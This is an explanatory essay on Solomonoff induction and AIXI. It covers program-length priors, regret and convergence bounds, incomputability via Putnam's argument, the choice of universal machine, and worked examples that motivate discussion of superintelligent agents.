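# Solomonoff induction and its role in arguments about superintelligent agents

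## Background on programs, probabilities and plans

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. Given any record of past observations, it assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. It does this by combining the predictions of every explanation that a computer program can express, giving more weight to explanations with shorter programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls it a "simple way to superintelligently predict sequences of data, given unlimited computing power" in *Solomonoff induction* (2015). No physical computer can run the method.

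People still reason from Solomonoff induction. AIXI, an imaginary agent introduced in 2000, is the matching ideal for action, and some writers on AI risk use the two to describe what a mind without practical limits would do. Whether their conclusions follow is disputed, and the dispute is hard to understand without a few ideas from computer science and probability.

### Observations as bits

Most people who look for a while at the sequence 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 will predict that 47 comes next, since each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it. This is an example of sequence prediction. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky between a believer and a sceptical computer scientist, starts from this puzzle and moves on to a robot with a webcam. One frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, at 32 bits of colour per pixel, is a string of about 66 million zeros and ones.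 At 60 frames a second, the robot takes in roughly 4 billion bits every second. Predicting what the robot will see if it rolls outside at dawn then means predicting how a very long string continues.

Problems that don't look like sequences can also be treated as sequence prediction. To tell cats from dogs, for example, we can write a sequence of pictures, each followed by its label, end with an unlabelled picture, and predict what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use this method to argue that any problem of learning from evidence can become a prediction problem. In this setting, a predictor is a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability that the next bit is 1.

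### Programs and their lengths

A rule or sequence is computable if some program produces it, where a program is a finite list of instructions that reaches each answer after finitely many steps. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so the entire sequence of pi's digits is computable, however long the later digits take to calculate.

Some well-defined questions have no computable answer. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Solomonoff induction draws on the output of all programs, including those that run forever without printing anything further, so the halting problem prevents any computer, however fast, from carrying it out.

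A universal machine is a fixed computer that can run any program. It reads a description of the program and some data, then does to the data what the program would do. An ordinary laptop is one, if we ignore its limited memory. Once we choose a universal machine, we can write every program as a string of bits and use the number of bits as a measure of complexity.

The Mandelbrot set is simple by this measure because a very short program can generate it, even though it shows new detail however far one zooms in. A program that prints every possible book is also short. A program that prints one particular book generally has to contain that book in some form, so a single book can be far more complex than the library of all possible books, as the Arbital dialogue points out. For the same reason, a day of video can be more complex than the laws of physics that govern everything in it.

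The count also depends on the machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate this with *Hamlet* in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. One can specify the play by its full text, by a compressed file if the reader has the software to unpack it, by a one-line download command if the reader has an internet connection, or by the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader knows the play by heart. In *Solomonoff induction*, a critical survey, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) reports that many people see this dependence as a main challenge for the theory.

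### Prior and posterior

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior. The rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are called posteriors.

Two rules from the Arbital dialogue can be used to predict the next ball after someone draws four white balls and then a green one from a closed barrel. On hypothesis A, the barrel started with ten white and ten green balls, and nobody puts any back. On hypothesis B, the share of white balls is fixed but unknown, with every share equally likely at the outset. Hypothesis B leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) that the next ball is white after M white balls and N green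 ones. Both hypotheses are easy to write as short programs that read the draws so far and print a probability for the next one.

- A gives the five draws a probability of 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17 × 10/16, or about 0.027.
- B gives them 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 1/6, or about 0.033.

With equal priors, the posteriors are about 45% for A and 55% for B. The chance that the sixth ball is white is 6/15 under A and 5/7 under B. The Bayesian forecast is the average of these two chances, weighted by the posteriors, or about 57%. Neither hypothesis is eliminated, though evidence can reduce the probability of one to almost zero. If the first ten balls had all been white, the posterior probability of A would be about 1 in 17,000.

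Assigning equal prior probability to every hypothesis is harmless when there are only two, but it prevents learning when every possible hypothesis is included. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone guesses that it sends 0 to 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit these three points, including a cubic formula (in arithmetic that wraps around at 19) that sends 0 to 9. The functions that fit are split evenly among the nineteen possible values at 0, so someone who starts with equal belief in every function has learned nothing about that value, and would still learn nothing from seeing the other fifteen nonzero inputs. Results like this are called No Free Lunch theorems. Knowing which priors have worked in the past doesn't solve the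 problem, because predicting that they will keep working also requires a prior.

According to Sterkenburg, Bayesians commonly accept that every prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances. Solomonoff was much more ambitious and proposed a single prior for every problem, based on the lengths of programs.

### Plans and superintelligence

Unlike a predictor, which only forecasts, an agent also acts, so it needs a plan. A plan is either a sequence of actions or a rule, usually called a policy, for choosing actions as observations come in. Plan space is the set of all plans an agent could write down or carry out.

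The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent with two possible actions at each of three steps has eight fixed sequences to choose from. If it also sees one bit after each action, it can follow a policy, which specifies the first action, the second action for each value of the first bit, and the third action for each of the four possible pairs of bits. That makes seven choices and 2^7 = 128 policies. With ten steps, there are 1,024 fixed sequences, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

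In this literature, a superintelligence is usually defined as a system that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't specify how the system works, so an argument that uses Solomonoff induction to support a claim about superintelligent agents must give some reason to expect that a system with those abilities would behave like ideal Solomonoff induction.

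### A short history

Solomonoff studied physics at Chicago, where he exchanged ideas with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to put inductive reasoning on a logical footing. In the summer of 1956 he attended the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested there that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered a problem that didn't seem to fit, which was to predict the rest of a sequence from its start. He published his own answer in a technical report in 1960 and a two-part paper in 1964. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) concedes that the paper has few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the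 Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied a precise framework in 1970 and 1971. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to produce AIXI. Yudkowsky and others then brought the predictor and AIXI into writing on AI risk as ideals, and in the last few years some machine learning researchers have used Solomonoff's theory to try to explain why large neural networks generalise as well as they do.

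### Why study a method that no machine can run

Yudkowsky answers in the Arbital dialogue with a story about chess. In the 1830s a showman toured America with the Turk, a figure at a cabinet that supposedly played chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe went to see it and wrote an exposé. (The dialogue dates the essay to 1833, but *Maelzel's Chess-Player* appeared in April 1836.) He correctly concluded that there was a man inside, but he also thought he could prove it without looking. He argued that each step in algebra follows from the one before, so gears can carry it out, as they did in Charles Babbage's calculating engine. But "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other" (reprinted in History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*), so he reasoned that a mind must be choosing the moves.

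Over a century later, Shannon (1950) showed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a machine could in principle find a best move, a point Poe had missed. The machine would go through all its possible moves, all the replies, and so on to the end of every game, then work backwards from the final positions. Every game must end, because the rules provide for a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The search is impossible in practice because there are too many lines of play. Shannon estimated about 10^120, assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves to a game. At a million lines a second, the search would take more than 10^90 years.

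No computer beat the world chess champion until Deep Blue did in 1997, and that took many new ideas as well as faster hardware. Yudkowsky grants this but argues that Shannon, unlike Poe, was no longer confused about what playing chess well consists of. If we can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand what we are asking for. He thinks Solomonoff did for learning from evidence what Shannon did for chess.

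A commenter, gjm, replied that the comparison is too generous to Solomonoff, because Shannon's perfect player needs an absurd but finite amount of computation. Shannon also described a version that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula (a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a pawn 1, and so on). For three moves by each side, he estimated that it would have to evaluate about a billion positions, which would take some sixteen minutes per move on a very optimistic guess about speed. He called such a machine slow and weak, but it does play chess. gjm reckoned that even a Babbage-style machine that looked a couple of turns ahead would beat some beginners, which is enough to refute Poe without appealing to infinite computers.

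Solomonoff induction has no such modest version. One can cap the length of the programs, but gjm claims that any cap high enough to leave a useful predictor would require more computation than the observable universe could have done in its lifetime, even if all its matter were a computer. Rough arithmetic supports this. There are about 2 × 10^90 strings of 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of text, and the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. A sceptic about mechanical reasoning could therefore object that no possible technology will ever carry out Solomonoff's method, an objection that could not be made to Shannon. Gjm describes a series of stages that starts with having no idea, moves to a solution with infinite computation, then through several grades of impossibly large computation, and ends with something that runs on real hardware. Solomonoff's theory takes the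 first step, and each of the remaining steps may take as much insight.

I think gjm is right about the analogy, but the reply doesn't refute the weaker case for studying the ideal, as gjm acknowledges. Gács and Vitányi, who admire the theory, say that the formula is incomputable and can serve only to embody principles that guide practical prediction. Sometimes it does guide prediction, as when *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) starts from Solomonoff induction, which has no time limit, and derives an efficient predictor. This is a step down gjm's ladder, but it depends on the large assumption that a program can feasibly estimate the length of a string's shortest description that runs within a time bound.

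Shannon's paper also illustrates a further limit on what we can learn from an ideal. It describes an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud over a position. One master looked at sixteen lines of play and 44 positions in total before choosing a move, and Shannon concluded that a good program should also be selective. Shannon knew what perfect play was, so he knew what his machine should approximate, but he could learn very little from this about how a strong player with limited time picks a move or what sort of mistakes that player makes. Forecasts about superintelligent agents require that second kind of knowledge, because those agents would also be strong players with limited time.

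## What Solomonoff induction is and what is proved about it

Solomonoff's prior has two standard definitions. One describes a computer running on random bits and shows why the prior favors short programs. The other describes a weighted average of hypotheses and makes the proofs easy.

### Random bits on the program tape

Take a universal machine that reads its program from one tape, bit by bit, and writes its output on another without ever erasing anything. Theorists call this a monotone machine. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the program tape and let the machine run. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output starts with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, writes it as a sum:

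M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over all minimal programs p that make the machine print x, whatever it prints afterwards. A program p is minimal if the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. Without this restriction, we would count the same coin tosses more than once, because every longer tape that starts with p also produces x.

A given 5-bit program comes up with probability 1/32, and a given 50-bit program with probability about 1 in 10^15. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that string has a vastly higher prior than a typical million-bit string, which has no program much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. This program contributes 2^(−K) to the sum and other programs add to it, so −log2 M(x) is typically slightly less than K, as Ebtekar and colleagues note.

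Given x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes the tapes whose output contradicts the data and keeps the relative weights of the others.

### A weighted average of hypotheses

For the averaging definition, list every hypothesis that a program can express. Each hypothesis is a rule ν that gives a probability ν(x) to every string x. Give it a prior weight w of 2^(−length of its program), and add up the weighted probabilities:

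ξ(x) = w1 ν1(x) + w2 ν2(x) + w3 ν3(x) + …

This amounts to tossing coins because of what the universal machine does with a random tape. The opening bits will be the code for some machine T, and if that code has n bits, the chance of drawing it is 2^(−n). The universal machine then imitates T, with the rest of the tape still random. The total probability of printing x is therefore the sum, over all machines T, of the chance of drawing T's code times the chance that T prints x when it runs on random bits. Each hypothesis is a machine's behaviour on random bits, weighted by the chance of drawing that machine's code.

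Some programs ignore the rest of the tape and print a fixed sequence. Others go on reading and use the random bits to draw their output from a probability distribution. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) calls these programs samplers. The simplest sampler copies the tape to the output, so its output is a sequence of fair coin flips. Solomonoff's method therefore doesn't assume that the world is deterministic.

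In 2013, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved the converse, that every mixture of this kind, for any choice of weights that a program can approximate from below, is also the universal prior of some universal machine. This result became the basis of the main philosophical objection to the theory.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and there are only three hypotheses, with invented program lengths. The real prior covers infinitely many hypotheses.

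| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Probability of 0101 | Weight × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alternate forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 16/512 | 64% |
| B: alternate for four bits, then all 1s | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 | 4% |
| C: fair coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/16 | 8/512 | 32% |

The weighted probabilities add up to 25/512. A predicts a 0 next, B predicts a 1, and C gives each a probability of 1/2, so the probability of a 0 is (16 + 0 + 4) / 25, or 0.8. If a 0 comes next, it refutes B, the probability of A rises from 64% to 80%, and C has the remaining 20%.

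C's line shows how the two definitions give the same value. As a hypothesis, C has weight 1/4 and gives 0101 a probability of 1/16, so it contributes 1/64, or 8/512. On the random tape, C's 2-bit code followed by the bits 0101 makes a 6-bit program that prints 0101, and coin tosses produce that program with probability 1/64 as well.

C also has the shortest program, and it had 88% of the weight before any data arrived. Its share falls because it spreads its probability over all sixteen four-bit strings, while A puts all of its probability on one. A and B fit the data equally well, so the sixteenfold gap between their weights comes entirely from the 4 extra bits in B's program.

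### Dominance and the regret bound

Log loss is a common way to score probability forecasts. If a predictor gives probability q to the bit that appears next, its loss is −log2 q bits. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and ten bits for 1/1,024. Because the probabilities at successive steps multiply, the total loss on a string x is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. The predictor's regret against a hypothesis is its loss minus that hypothesis's loss.

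A proof that the mixture ξ has bounded regret against any hypothesis ν with weight w takes three lines:

1. ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x), because ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and w ν(x) is one of them.
2. −log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 w − log2 ν(x), taking minus the logarithm of both sides.
3. loss of ξ − loss of ν ≤ −log2 w.

The property in line 1 is called dominance. When the weight is 2^(−length), the bound in line 3 is the length of the hypothesis's program.

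In the example, the mixture gave 0101 a probability of 25/512, so it lost log2(512/25), or about 4.4 bits. A lost nothing, so the regret against A is about 4.4 bits, within the bound of 5. If the alternation continues, C's share shrinks towards zero and the regret against A rises towards 5 bits without exceeding it. C lost 4 bits on the same data, so the regret against C is about 0.4 bits, within the bound of 2.

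The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows the formula chooses every bit. But the bound only limits how much worse the mixture does than each program. If no program predicts the data well, the mixture may not either, and a well-chosen program can beat it on a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a string of zeros, on which the mixture always has some loss and a program that prints only zeros has none.

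The allowance can also be enormous. In the Arbital dialogue, the believer says theorems establish that Solomonoff induction can spot hidden patterns "way better" than the mathematician Terence Tao, since the mixture contains an exact copy of him. The regret bound shows only that the mixture's total loss exceeds the copy's by no more than the length of the copy's program. Suppose this program takes 10^15 bits. The mixture could then lose as much as if it had guessed blindly at every bit of the robot's webcam feed for almost three days, although this loss per bit shrinks to zero over an endless sequence.

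### Convergence to the true probabilities

A stronger result is available if we assume that some computable source generates the data. The source may be random, like a loaded die, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the universal predictor then converges to the true probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 0, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over infinitely many steps, is at most

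(ln 2 / 2) × K, where K is the complexity of the source.

For a 100-bit source, the bound is about 35. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) gives the bound as ½ ln(1/w), where w is the source's prior weight. The two forms are equal when w is 2^(−K).

The proof applies the regret bound to the true source. Regret against it is at most K bits on every string, so the average regret is also at most K bits, or K ln 2 in natural units. This average is a sum of terms, one for each step, that measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. By a standard inequality, each term is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities. The squared differences therefore add up to at most (K ln 2)/2 on average, which is Solomonoff's figure.

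Large errors must become rare because the expected total squared error over infinitely many steps is finite. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that if this total is at most c, the expected number of steps with an error greater than ε is at most c/ε². For a 100-bit source, the expected number of errors greater than 0.1 is therefore at most about 3,500 over the whole infinite sequence. If the source is also deterministic, the regret bound implies that the predictor can give the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because it loses at least one bit each time.

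These bounds do not specify when the errors occur. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 for a million bits and then prints 1s forever has a short program, because a million is easy to describe. Yet the predictor will be almost certain of another alternation right up to the change. The bounds allow this error however late it comes, which is one reason later writers could worry about malign hypotheses, which predict well for a time in order to mislead.

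The 100-bit figure can also apply to real statistical models, whose parameters nobody knows in advance, because the mixture includes programs that learn, such as Laplace's rule of succession. Troiani and Murfet extend this to a broad class of Bayesian models. For each model, they construct a single machine that draws rough parameter values from the model's prior, then refines them step by step as it prints data. The machine gives any data set a probability within a factor of about 5 of the one the full Bayesian model gives. By dominance, the universal prior then loses at most a constant number of bits more than the Bayesian model does, however much data arrives. With ordinary parameters, the number of bits lost while learning them grows only as half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the amount of data.

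The assumption of a computable source is still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". The regret bound is the safer of the two results because it does not need this assumption.

### Why no program can be a universal predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Carnap's programme of inductive logic with a proof that applies equally to Solomonoff's. Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can meet both requirements.

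Every computable predictor does badly on some computable sequence. The sequence can be built one bit at a time by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less, which always exists. Since the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. The predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while predicting with the program that prints the sequence would give no loss.

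We can defeat Laplace's rule by always writing the bit it considers less likely, settling ties with a 0. Before any data, the rule gives 0 and 1 equal chances, so we write 0. It then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1. The chances are even again, so we write 0. The result is 010101…, a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. The same method defeats more sophisticated predictors, though it produces less obvious sequences. Adding such a sequence to a mixture as another hypothesis creates a new predictor, which fails on a different sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a rival that predicts the sequence correctly runs in about the same time as the predictor it defeats.

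The mixture of all computable hypotheses can't be computable, because it eventually predicts every computable pattern. Its uncomputability comes from the halting problem, which prevents any program from listing all the hypotheses that always produce an answer and no others.

Levin got around this by also including candidates that are not proper probability distributions. For example, a program that prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything more gives the string 01 a probability of 1, but gives both 010 and 011 a probability of 0. A rule like this, where the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x, is called a semi-measure. Levin's class contains every semi-measure that is semi-computable, which means that a program can approximate its values from below, possibly with no way to compute how close the approximation is.

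This larger class does have a computable list, because a program can list all monotone machines without checking how they behave. It also has a member that dominates all the others, the universal prior. An algorithm can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding 2^(−length) to a total each time a program prints x. So Putnam's argument does not rule out a universal prior that belongs to the same class as the hypotheses it dominates.

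Prediction, however, uses the ratio M(x1) / M(x). As a program improves its estimates, the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can rise or fall. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contains the first proof that the resulting predictor is not semi-computable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that reuses Putnam's trick.

Suppose that a program could approach the predicted probability of a 1 from below. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's estimate passes one half, writing a 0, and repeating this forever. The estimate must eventually pass one half each time, because a sequence that continues with only 1s is computable and the predictor converges on computable sequences. A program can carry out this procedure, so the resulting sequence is also computable. But the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half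 just before each of the infinitely many 0s. This contradicts its convergence on computable sequences, so the supposed program cannot exist.

Solomonoff induction is still limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right prediction, though no program can tell when it has settled. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal of a perfect agent, because it means that there is an anytime algorithm, which we can interrupt at any point and which improves with more time. The universal prior meets this requirement once we rescale its predictions to add up to one.

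Sterkenburg objects that anyone who uses such an algorithm has to stop it at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the program and the algorithm together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no program could make that decision, the method was never usable. He also questions the need for semi-measures if we are willing to give up computability altogether, since the plain mixture of computable hypotheses also converges on every computable source and rests on the more natural assumption that the data come from one. Allowing predictors that are only limit-computable doesn't restore universality either, because Putnam's construction works again at that level and at every level above it.

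### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits how much. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running an interpreter, a program of some fixed length c. Switching machines therefore lengthens an object's shortest program by at most c bits and lowers its prior by at most a factor of 2^c. But c can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines chosen. Even for an interpreter of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, 2^c has more than 3,000 digits.

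In the 0101 example, a different machine could encode A in 9 bits and B in 5. The weighted probabilities of A and B would then swap, and the chance that the next bit is 0 would fall from 80% to 20%. Both machines are universal, and the theory so far gives no reason to prefer either. More data narrows the gap between their predictions. After twelve alternating bits, the chance that the next bit is 0 is 99.9% on the original machine and 98.5% on the altered one.

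Rathmanner and Hutter rely on this kind of recovery. They accept that for any short string and any continuation, some machine makes that continuation the most probable. But they argue that the choice of machine stops mattering as the data grow, and that in practice the data are never short, because we can put everything we already know in front of the string we want to continue. If that includes all of science, almost any machine should give much the same answer.

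That reply depends on whether the machines or the data are fixed first. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, their predictions converge with probability 1, provided that the source is computable. But for any fixed data, however long, we can find a machine that gives nearly any prediction we want. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never converge. The scientific preamble therefore makes perverse machines more contrived but doesn't exclude them. Excluding them requires a definition of a natural machine, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists finding such a definition as the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest.

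For a long time, Solomonoff regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective way to choose one. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reports that Solomonoff's view changed in his later writings, where he accepted the choice as subjective and treated it as a way to include prior information.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that two defenses of Solomonoff induction can't be used together. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by saying that computable approximations exist, but Neth argues that these approximations need not converge.

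Putnam's construction shows how two computable approximations can fail ever to agree, even though both have an equal claim to approximate Solomonoff's ideal. An approximation built on one machine is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. On some other machine, a very short and fast program prints that sequence, and an approximation built on that machine can predict it almost perfectly from early on.

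Neth's argument seems decisive to me against anyone who relies on both replies at once. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff's later position, because someone who accepts that the choice of machine is subjective doesn't need to appeal to convergence to defend it. But taking that position means giving up his original ambition of a single prior for every problem.

### Whether simplicity does any work

People often credit Solomonoff with justifying Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. In outline, the argument is that his predictors favour simple continuations of the data and provably converge on the truth, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

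Sterkenburg criticises this argument using the exact match between the two definitions. The predictors that favour short programs on some universal machine are the same as those that average over all semi-computable hypotheses with some choice of semi-computable weights. So the premise that they favour simplicity amounts to the premise that they assume a semi-computable source. The convergence theorem shows that they succeed when the source is semi-computable, so the argument shows only that predictors which make a certain assumption do well when it is true. The same is true of any Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses, whatever is on the list.

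The three-line proof uses the weight w but does not depend on where w came from. If A were assigned 9 bits and B 5, the proof would still work, and only the sizes of the bounds would change. In his 2026 survey, Sterkenburg makes the same point about the coin tosses that fill the program tape. Subject to some technical conditions, the coin could be heavily biased, so that short programs no longer have any special standing, and the class of priors would stay the same. He concludes that dominance accounts for the success of these predictors and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports a result that fits this view: some semi-measures dominate every semi-computable hypothesis, with the same optimality as Solomonoff's prior, without being Solomonoff priors.

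A weak form of Occam's razor still holds. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than one, so only finitely many can exceed any given positive value, and sufficiently long programs must have tiny weights under every prior. But we can still rank the first billion hypotheses however we like, and this gives no reason to trust one machine's short programs more than another's. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which is sympathetic to the algorithmic view, reviews Sterkenburg's criticism and concludes that the question is not yet settled.

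In the newest defence, Ebtekar and colleagues give up the claim that simplicity is absolute. They agree that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose to measure the length of programs from an "information vantage point", which is a universal machine with access to everything the predictor's designer already knows, including all the programming languages and data on the internet. On this measure, a program is short if it is easy to obtain from that information, as *Hamlet* is for someone who has a copy. Preferring short programs then means preferring methods that we could actually obtain.

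They also prove a sharper regret bound. The older bound was the length of the rival's program, which can be far larger than necessary. For example, including a billion random bits in a rival's code makes its program at least a billion bits long, even though those bits contain no information about the data. The new bound is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what the vantage point already supplies, plus a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. Random bits therefore add almost nothing to the bound. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results can still win by a wide margin, but only because somebody put the results there. They also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

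This improves on Rathmanner and Hutter's reply because it explains why losing to some programs is not a defect in a predictor. The choice of machine still matters to some extent, because the constant remains and choosing a suitable machine keeps it small. Much of Sterkenburg's position also stands, since a designer's existing knowledge now supplies most of the bias that simplicity was supposed to provide.

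In 2016 Sterkenburg himself thought a similar idea was the most promising way to read the theory. He wrote that computability is a strange restriction to place on nature but a natural one to place on our own methods, and that a predictor that did as well as any method we could devise would be the best we could hope for. By 2026 he had given up this view, because the predictor that does so well is not itself a method we could devise. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their predictor isn't one either, and offer it as the best possible inference for someone with unlimited computing power.

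## How AIXI turns prediction into a search over plans

AIXI adds a goal and a way of choosing actions to Solomonoff's predictor. The goal is to maximize expected total reward. To choose each action, AIXI scores every plan it could follow and takes the best. Describing this as a search through all programs, as people often do, conflates three operations, only one of which selects an action.

### Weighing, finding and choosing

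Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses and forecasts by summing over all the programs that fit the data, as in the 0101 example, without selecting anything.

Levin search does find a particular program. Suppose we want the prime factors of a large number and have two algorithms, but don't know which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory* suggests running both side by side at half speed and stopping when either produces the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin extended this from two algorithms to all of them. Each program gets a share of the computer's time equal to 2^(−length), so every added bit halves the share. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct one.

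If an n-bit program solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^n times as long as running that program and checking its answer. When running and checking take one second, the limit is about 12 days for a 20-bit program and about 4 × 10^22 years for a 100-bit program.

Levin recalls that he came to his search method while excited by Kolmogorov's and Solomonoff's use of a universal machine to define complexity. Levin search is easy to confuse with the universal prior because both use the factor 2^(−length), which is a share of computing time in the search and a degree of belief in the prior.

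Levin search works only where we can check an answer quickly, as we can check factors by multiplying them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the check with a search for proofs that a program is correct. His algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program, after a start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, does not fit the form Levin search requires. We have no quick test for whether an action was the best available.

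AIXI gives each plan a score and chooses the plan with the highest score, which is called argmax search. Levin search can stop at its first success, but argmax search has to consider every plan, because the next one might score higher. This is also why errors in the scores matter so much in later arguments about graders.

### The equation

AIXI and its environment take turns for m cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. Rewards can be rare, such as +1 for winning a game of chess and 0 for every move before that. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this rule for the action in cycle k:

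a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum covers every program q that prints the observations and rewards o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m when the universal machine gives it the actions a_1 … a_m. This is the universal prior again, except that the hypotheses now take actions as input. Programs that contradict the history so far drop out, and AIXI learns in no other way.
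- The square bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- Each Σ(o r) averages over what the agent might observe at that step.
- Each max takes the best action at a later step, given everything the agent will have observed by then.
- The argmax at the front returns the best action for the present cycle. AIXI carries it out, reads the result and does the whole calculation again.

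The weights in the last sum are priors. Converting them to posteriors would divide every action's score by the same number, so AIXI would still choose the same action. As in prediction, the sum needs no extra term for random environments.

### Two levers

Suppose only two hypotheses remain. In world W1, which has probability 0.6, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In W2, which has probability 0.4, the rewards are reversed. The agent gets two pulls.

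| Plan | Reward in W1 | Reward in W2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Right, right | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right, left | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Left, then the lever that pays | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Right, then the lever that pays | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The best fixed sequence earns 1.2 on average. Pulling left and then reacting to the result earns 1.6, because the first reward reveals which world the agent is in. AIXI calculates this figure by working backwards from the second pull. If the first reward is 1, it will know it is in W1 and can earn 1 more by pulling left again. If the first reward is 0, it will know it is in W2 and can earn 1 by switching. Pulling left first is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

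Max and Σ alternate in the equation because the agent chooses each action knowing only what it has observed so far. If both maximisations came first, the agent would have to choose both actions before seeing anything, and the result would be 1.2. If both came after the averaging, the agent would know the world before its first pull, and the result would be 2.

AIXI therefore searches over policies. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives another form of the agent that makes this explicit. For each policy, the agent adds up the total reward the policy would earn in every program that fits the history, weighting each program by 2^(−length), and then follows the policy with the largest sum. A theorem in the same paper states that the two forms produce the same actions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture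 of all environments.

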